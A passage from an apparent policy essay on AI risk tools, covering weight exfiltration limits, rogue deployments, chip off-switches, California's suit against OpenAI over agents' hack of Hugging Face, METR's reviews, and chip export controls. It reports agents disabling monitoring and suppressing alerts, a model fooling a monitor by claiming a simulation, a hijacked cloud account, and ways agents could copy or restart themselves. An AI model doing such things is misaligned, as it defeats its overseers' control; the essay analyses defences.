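Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards are less dependable. One that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor, like the model, accepted this as true. OpenAI has also reported agents suppressing alerts and disabling monitoring in everyday internal use, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

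### Could a model copy itself out?

An AI system trying to escape its developer's control permanently would need a copy of its weights and somewhere to run it. The agents in July needed neither, because they were trying to pass a test. But they had internet access for about five days, which would have been plenty of time to send out a 500-gigabyte file of their model's weights if they had also been able to read it. A hardware limit of 40 kilobytes a second would have restricted them to about 17 gigabytes in that time, or 3.5 percent of the file.

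Weight security can therefore stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the measures against the company's own models. But weight security has to treat the model as an insider, because AI agents now work from researchers' accounts, and a system designed against foreign hackers may trust any request from those accounts. The agents must not be able to change the limit on outgoing data, or to get around it by each sending a small piece of the weights.

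Running the copy is harder than making it, though perhaps not by much, since one or two servers are enough. During its incident, Mythos 5 tried and failed to find money for a phone number, which suggests that buying server time would have been difficult. But the agents at OpenAI got into a cloud account that belonged to another company's customer. Identity checks on people who rent chips don't stop an AI from using a hijacked account, although the real customer may notice the bill.

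A model could also run unmonitored copies of itself on the developer's own chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this danger, which it calls a rogue deployment, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary, the main finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. Limits on outgoing data don't address this threat, because the weights never leave the developer's systems. The developer needs to know what is running on each of its chips.

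### An off-switch in the chip

A usage meter could in principle help with that last task by reporting work that doesn't match the developer's own records, but it would have recorded the July attack as a normal test.

An offline licence could halt the chips, but only when their allowance ran out or someone decided to stop them. OpenAI could already stop its tests with ordinary software. In June its staff decided not to, and in July they restarted testing before they understood what had happened. A hardware switch wouldn't have changed either decision. It would be more useful if agents had taken over the software that starts and stops other programs, or if a developer ignored a lawful order to stop.

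Even then, the switch has to be out of the agents' reach. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) models a data centre run by five AI agents with separate jobs, such as scheduling and cyber defence. After the authorities ordered a program to stop, no single agent could restart it, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents could. For instance, one agent could create a standby copy that the order didn't cover, and another could start it. The model is theoretical, and Sahoo and Shenk chose the permissions themselves, so the numbers aren't evidence about real data centres. But the example gives a reason to make a stop order cover later copies, and to test agents' permissions in combination as well as one by one.

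### Making the developer answer for it

Incident reporting, audits and lawsuits can reach the developer, which has money, a legal identity and the power to change how it runs its tests. California is now testing what a lawsuit can achieve. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

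The suit relies on two older kinds of law, covering unfair business practices and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the 80 or so incidents in the complaint would cost OpenAI $400,000, about the value of the free AI credits that Wijk and colleagues used to investigate one incident. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The bigger risks to OpenAI are a court order to change how it works and the loss of any profits from the alleged practices.

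OpenAI's own timeline supports the claim that the company could have foreseen the attack, since staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. But the service's earlier flaws differed from those used in July, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for security incidents didn't know how significant the message board was. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

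The complaint in the case alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of them. Some of the omitted incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders couldn't judge that.

Lawsuits can also discourage openness. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures and gave outsiders access, and much of that material is useful to a prosecutor. Another developer might decide it is safer to write less down. A compulsory reporting rule reduces this problem because developers can then be penalized for staying silent too. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

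### How well can outsiders check?

Relying on the developers' first accounts is risky. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims so early. It had also missed one of the four incidents in its first search.

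METR has done most of the published outside reviews, on quite different terms.

| Review in 2026 | What METR could see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | OpenAI set the scope and could redact; no access to the main model |
| Risk of misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | No underlying data; Anthropic could veto publication |
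| AI speeding up research at Anthropic, November | The risk report and extensive private data | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

The August team could describe what the agents did, but the agreement excluded assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs were any good. The three of them also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

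In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. That reassurance will stop holding as models improve. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, which counts in its favour, but the three reviewers worked from the company's own report, so they could test its reasoning but not its facts.

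Evaluators with more access may still be unable to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on this disagreement, because keeping know-how from rivals also keeps it from the public.

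*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, has too few people, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared the company's plan to embed outside evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. Gyges is right to criticise METR's legal position, but goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published unwelcome findings. Wijk and colleagues admit that worrying about future access affected some of their edits to the report, although they stand by its conclusions. Illinois's compulsory audits could fix part of this problem from 2028, if the auditors understand the models as well as METR does.

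### When the people in control are the danger

A company or government might also deliberately use AI to gain power it has no right to, such as by spying on opponents or replacing officials who would refuse an unlawful order. There is no documented case of anyone seizing power this way, so the argument is about what the tools would allow. Making AI more obedient doesn't help because, as Sahoo and Shenk point out, a faction or company can still fully control AI systems after the lawful authorities have lost control of them.

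Refusal training doesn't bind a developer, which can train a version that refuses nothing. It can restrain a government that depends on a private supplier, but the government can look for a more willing one, as the Pentagon could after it blacklisted Anthropic. Weight security protects the owner's control of a model, even if the owner misuses it. But it can make misuse harder if several people have to approve any unusual use, so that one executive can't act alone.

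Licensing moves power from developers to the government, and each has reasons to want a law that mostly restrains the other. The order that shut down Fable in June showed how large the government's power can be. Anthropic objected to the order but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Anthropic drew criticism, however, for a leaked bill it had drafted and shared with Congress, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. The bill would have overridden many state laws, and the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin argued that it would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a developer's systems. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better, and that harsh criticism of companies as large as Anthropic is healthy.

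Any tool that restricts advanced AI to a few people or organizations makes this risk somewhat worse, even if it works well against terrorists and thieves. Publishing model weights reduces the risk, but less than its supporters hope, because few people can afford to run a model at scale. By the earlier estimates, a newspaper or an opposition party with one eight-chip server could run about 200 agents, while a company with 100,000 chips could run 2.5 million. Open weights would help the smaller group check documents or find flaws in its own security, but would not let it match the company.

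The downside of restricting access also depends on what is restricted. Citizens don't hold a government to account by designing viruses, so withholding that ability from the public barely weakens checks on power. Withholding the best general models weakens them much more, because lawyers, journalists and courts could use those models to hold the people who already have them to account.

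## Where are tools defended with threats they cannot affect?

Officials and researchers sometimes justify a tool with a threat it can't affect. The US government did this in January 2025, when it defended limits on large chip shipments partly by citing the danger that AI would help amateurs build biological weapons. Its earlier chip rules had a narrower purpose that suited them much better. A poorly justified tool may still work against other actors or help indirectly. The table shows, for each of five claims, whether the tool can affect the threat.

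| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls keep AI from terrorists, amateur weapon-makers and ordinary hackers | Fails directly, may hold indirectly | They need few controlled chips or none, but slower Chinese developers could mean later open models |
| Chip controls deny AI to China's armed forces | Holds in part | Some military work needs thousands of chips, and some needs one small processor |
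| Licences based on training compute stop rogue individuals | Holds indirectly | A licence binds the developer whose model they would use |
| Refusal training protects against hostile states | Holds in part | It matters only until the state has a model as good |
| Limits on American open-weight models deny AI to China | Mostly fails | China already makes the best open models |

### How the case for chip controls widened

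In its October 2022 rule on the People's Republic of China (PRC), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization" and for surveillance. The weapons of mass destruction it described were those of a state that uses supercomputers to model nuclear explosions and missiles. The rule also has "anti-terrorism" controls, a legal category that for these chips covers exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea and does not concern terrorist cells.

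The bureau kept the same purpose in October 2023, when it said it was further restricting China's ability to "modernize its military capabilities". It exempted chips not meant for data centres if their total processing performance was below 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's. It also asked the public how to exempt more chips that posed no concern for training large AI systems. Those choices make sense in a rule aimed at a state or a large company, but they would be strange in one aimed at terrorists, who could run a small model on one of the exempt chips.

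The government defended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced, on much broader grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) said the aim was to "keep advanced AI models out of the hands of malicious actors" and listed chemical and biological weapons and "powerful offensive cyber operations" among the dangers. The rule itself, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited an intelligence assessment that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" who want weapons of mass destruction, and a Homeland Security finding that covered both states and non-state actors.

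The dangers are real, but the rule's chip limits would have done almost nothing to reduce them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that an order of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips would need no licence, and that the overwhelming majority of orders were that small. This exemption did not apply to countries under a US arms embargo. If each chip was about as fast as an H100, such an order could run some 42,000 agents on an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters, far more than an ordinary criminal group would need. The same chips would take almost five years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The exemption was therefore reasonable for a rule about who trains frontier models, but it did not restrict non-experts.

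The bureau's November 2026 rule on rented chips went back to a narrower aim, preventing the training of advanced models, which its threshold suits.

One part of export law can help against weapons of mass destruction without relying on a list of chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the "catch-all" controls that the United States created in the early 1990s. They forbid anyone to export any American product without a licence if the exporter knows it will help make a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Knowing includes being aware of a "high probability" and deliberately avoiding the facts. A related rule forbids Americans to support such work anywhere in the world, even if they use only foreign or open-source software. An American consultant who used a Chinese open-weight model to help a foreign group make a biological weapon would already be breaking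 the law.

The catch-all controls apply to suppliers who know what a customer plans to do. CSET acknowledges that they don't cover exporters who don't know this, foreigners abroad who use foreign products, or activity inside the United States that involves no foreigner. A chatbot company with millions of users will rarely know what one of them is planning, so the controls do little to stop a lone attacker, though they are useful for deterring suppliers.

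### Small-scale military use

The 2022 rule has a stronger justification when it comes to China's armed forces, although its examples differ greatly in how many chips they need. The bureau mentioned nuclear weapons design, mass surveillance, logistics, and autonomous systems for radar and jamming. Simulating weapons and monitoring a whole country take a great deal of computing power. A jammer or a planning staff needs so little that the Chinese government could supply it in almost any shortage by giving it priority.

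The bureau had a good reason to cover civilian buyers too. It wrote that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for military use. Holding back commercial models also holds back the armed forces that use them, but it doesn't disable a weapon that already works with an older model.

### Licences and rogue individuals

The January 2025 rule also included a form of compute-based licensing, because it controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Officials defended this part of the rule, too, by citing the threat of a non-expert with a weapon.

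Their own example is a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could give a non-expert instructions and help with troubleshooting. It fits the threshold badly because specialised biology models are small. By the earlier estimate, training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 6×10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. Fine-tuning a mid-sized open model takes about one ten-millionth of the threshold. Simply lowering the threshold isn't the answer, because Puri's study of small models showed that this would catch a great many ordinary businesses.

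The licence could still have helped indirectly. The rule set security conditions for storing advanced models abroad, and preventing theft would also stop thieves from leaking the models to amateurs. However, it exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Those exemptions were sensible, because restricting a model adds little when anyone can download a better one. But with them, the licence could keep a dangerous ability from amateurs only until an open model had the same ability.

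Requiring a domestic licence to release models would affect rogue individuals more directly, but only by changing what developers publish, so the argument for it has to be about developers.

### Refusals and hostile states

Anthropic's concern about state weapons programmes was a fair reason to widen Fable 5's biology restrictions, but that reason no longer applies once those states can run an equally good model themselves.

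States can also be more patient than novices. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security plan by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, reports that some AI systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts to get round their safeguards before one succeeded. Almost any novice would give up long before that. A program that made one attempt a minute would make about 43,000 in a month, and an intelligence service could spread them over many accounts to avoid notice. Monitoring may catch the attempts anyway, but that would be evidence for monitoring rather than for the safeguards.

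Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that aid terrorist activity. They rely on other means to counter powerful states.

### Open weights and China

In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting the open-weight models then available. Matthew Eitel of CEPA reports that the agency also wanted the government to keep the power to act later, in case "countries of concern" exploited the technology. Eitel points out that China was already building its own open models, and that Stanford researchers had admitted using Chinese open-source technology to develop a powerful model.

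The argument for denial has weakened since then. Stopping an American company from publishing a model no better than Kimi K3 would deny Chinese developers very little. A ban would matter if the model were well ahead of China's best. Based on the average lag that Epoch AI measured, publishing a new frontier model could save a Chinese developer about seven months.

Before controlling an emerging technology, American regulators must by law consider its development in foreign countries, how the control would affect development in the United States, and how well it would limit the technology's spread (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that controls on chips also have limited benefits. That seems right about software that others already publish, but too pessimistic about chips, which a factory has to make one at a time.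 The requirement also doesn't apply to every control. In 2022 regulators controlled chipmaking machines by a different legal route because they considered the matter too urgent for the public comment period that the emerging-technology process requires.

The threat from terrorists is a better reason to limit open models than the threat from China. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists, to keep them from terrorists, who would need to download them. The ban depends on China agreeing, and China might, since an engineered virus would endanger its own population too.

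### A strategy that assigns tools to actors

Hendrycks and colleagues divide threats by actor before they choose tools, which avoids most of the problems above.

- **Rival superpowers:** deterrence. Each side would know that the other could sabotage a project that threatened it, through spying, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.
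- **Terrorists and small pariah states:** denial, through control of chips, protection of weights, and safeguards on models.
- **AI systems themselves:** isolation from outside networks, monitoring, and training that makes models easier to control.

The division exists because a superpower has a lot to lose and will respond to threats, while a terrorist may not, so governments have to limit what the terrorist can do.

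This leads them to reject a goal that many in the field take for granted, securing model weights against the most capable states. They think this would take years and require removing many of the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would protect weights against terrorists and insiders instead, and they consider the public release of a dangerous model potentially far worse than its theft by a rival. They also prefer liability to licensing, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Under their proposal, the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

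Their case for using chip export controls against rogue actors doesn't work. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium and conclude that export controls "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors". Their evidence is a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing used to train a model and its score on standard tests. But every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium, whereas a model only has to be trained once, and anyone with the weights can then copy it. Chip controls could stop North Korea from training a frontier model, but not a terrorist cell from downloading one.

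The plan for superpowers has a weakness of its own, because a state can deter only the projects it can find. If developers can train leading models on fewer chips, as Anthropic has, a rival's project becomes easier to hide. A government that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a rival's project could also start the conflict it wanted to prevent.

### Would slowing China slow criminals?

Defenders of chip controls argue that slowing Chinese developers also delays the open-weight models that criminals download, which is a good answer to the complaint that criminals don't need many chips.

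The size of the delay depends on how much computing power the controls remove. On the assumptions used earlier to estimate China's lag, halving a developer's chips would set it back about three months. As long as the controls kept Chinese developers at half the chips they would otherwise have, every new ability would reach criminals about three months later than it would without them.

Three things could shrink that delay. First, another developer might publish an equal model before the Chinese company does. Suppose the controls push the Chinese release from six months after the American original to nine. If a company elsewhere publishes at eight months, the controls delay criminals' access by two months instead of three. Second, Chinese companies might make up some of the loss through distillation. Third, a chip shortage might lead a company to publish a model it would otherwise have kept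 on its own servers, in which case the controls could bring criminals a new ability sooner.

Nobody has measured how these effects compare. A net delay of a month or two is plausible, which would help people fix software much more than it would help them develop vaccines. This is a much better argument than the one officials gave in January 2025, but it means that slowing criminals is a side benefit of a policy aimed at Chinese companies.

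### When do weak layers add up?

No single tool has to stop everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which each defence is a slice with holes and several slices together leave few ways through. If three defences each stop half of all attackers, and they fail independently, only one attacker in eight gets past all three:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The calculation is wrong when the same attackers avoid several defences at once. Suppose 100 people want a model's help to build a virus. Sixty use a hosted model and 40 use a downloaded one. The hosted model has three safeguards, each of which stops half the people who reach it.

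| Defences | People who get through |
|---|---|
| Three safeguards on the hosted model | 7.5 of 60 hosted users, plus all 40 others: 47.5 |
| The same, plus a fourth such safeguard | 43.75 |
| The three safeguards, plus chip controls | 47.5 |
| The three safeguards, plus DNA screening that stops half of everyone | 23.75 |

An evaluator who tested each safeguard alone against all 100 people would find that it stopped 30 of them. Multiplying the three results would predict that about 34 people get through (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but the true number is 47.5. The developer can't get the number below 40 by adding safeguards, because they don't affect the 40 people with downloaded models. DNA screening lowers the number far more because those 40 people need DNA too. Chip controls don't lower it, since none of the 100 needs a controlled chip.

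Layered filters protect less well against attackers who can learn from their failures. Suppose three filters each let through one attempt in ten. An attacker who sees only that an attempt has failed needs about 1,000 tries on average. One who can see which filter stopped the attempt, and can keep the parts that worked, can beat the filters one at a time in about 30 tries. Limiting the number of tries helps a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend identity checks partly because they make it harder for a banned user to come back and try again.

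A layered defence is sound when its layers block different things that the same attacker needs. Model safeguards, DNA screening and police work come close to doing this, unlike four filters on the same chatbot.

### Building early, and rules with several aims

Some tools, such as usage meters in chips, take so long to set up that a government has to start before the threat arrives. Starting early makes sense only if the future attacker will need what the tool controls, but the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability falls over time. By the time a meter meant to catch a terrorist's training run was in place, the run would be too small for it to detect.

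Threats that grow with the number of chips are a better reason to build tools early. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an AI system that copies itself into data centres around the world. A good record of who has which chips and how they use them might help to find the copies, and nobody could create one quickly. The Commerce Department's 2024 advice on open-weight models was a less restrictive way to prepare, because it left existing models unrestricted and kept the power to restrict later ones.

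A rule can also have several purposes. The White House defended the January 2025 rule as a way to keep frontier training in the United States, keep advanced AI from countries of concern, and ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". If a rule achieves one of these aims, its failure to stop terrorists is not enough reason to reject it.

Each purpose still needs its own test, because the purposes can conflict. When the government loosened the rules on selling H200s to China a year later, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". They may well do so by bringing in money, but they also give Chinese developers better chips, which works against the purpose of the 2022 rule. Unless officials say in advance which purpose matters most, they can defend almost any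 change by naming whichever purpose it serves.

### What a mismatch costs

The most obvious danger is false assurance. A week after the US government announced that it would keep advanced AI from malicious actors, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the leading American models on many reasoning tests. Malicious actors could download it regardless of any limits on chip shipments.

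Rules aimed at the wrong threat also waste effort. One commenter told the bureau that its 2022 rules affected tens of millions of components, goods and programs, each of which needed some kind of check. Another warned that small companies would block lawful sales because they couldn't understand the rules. The bureau disagreed that the rules were so hard to follow, but it simplified them. The burden on companies may be worth it to slow a rival's training runs, but it does very little to stop terrorists.

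People may also stop trusting a tool that does work. Phishing gangs plainly don't need H100s, so someone who hears chip controls defended as protection against them may conclude that the controls are useless against everyone. Something similar happened with export controls on encryption. Eitel recalls that the Clinton administration loosened them in 1996, after they had left innocent internet users abroad less secure "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". The June 2026 order against Fable risked the same loss of trust, because officials used a rule about foreigners to deal with a bypass that any American could have used.

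When a tool is defended with a threat it cannot affect, the greatest harm may be that nobody builds other defences. If officials count a chip rule as protection against biological weapons, they have less reason to pay for masks or to make every DNA supplier check its orders. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect denial to work forever, and they want governments to use the time it gains to strengthen power and water systems and stockpile protective equipment.
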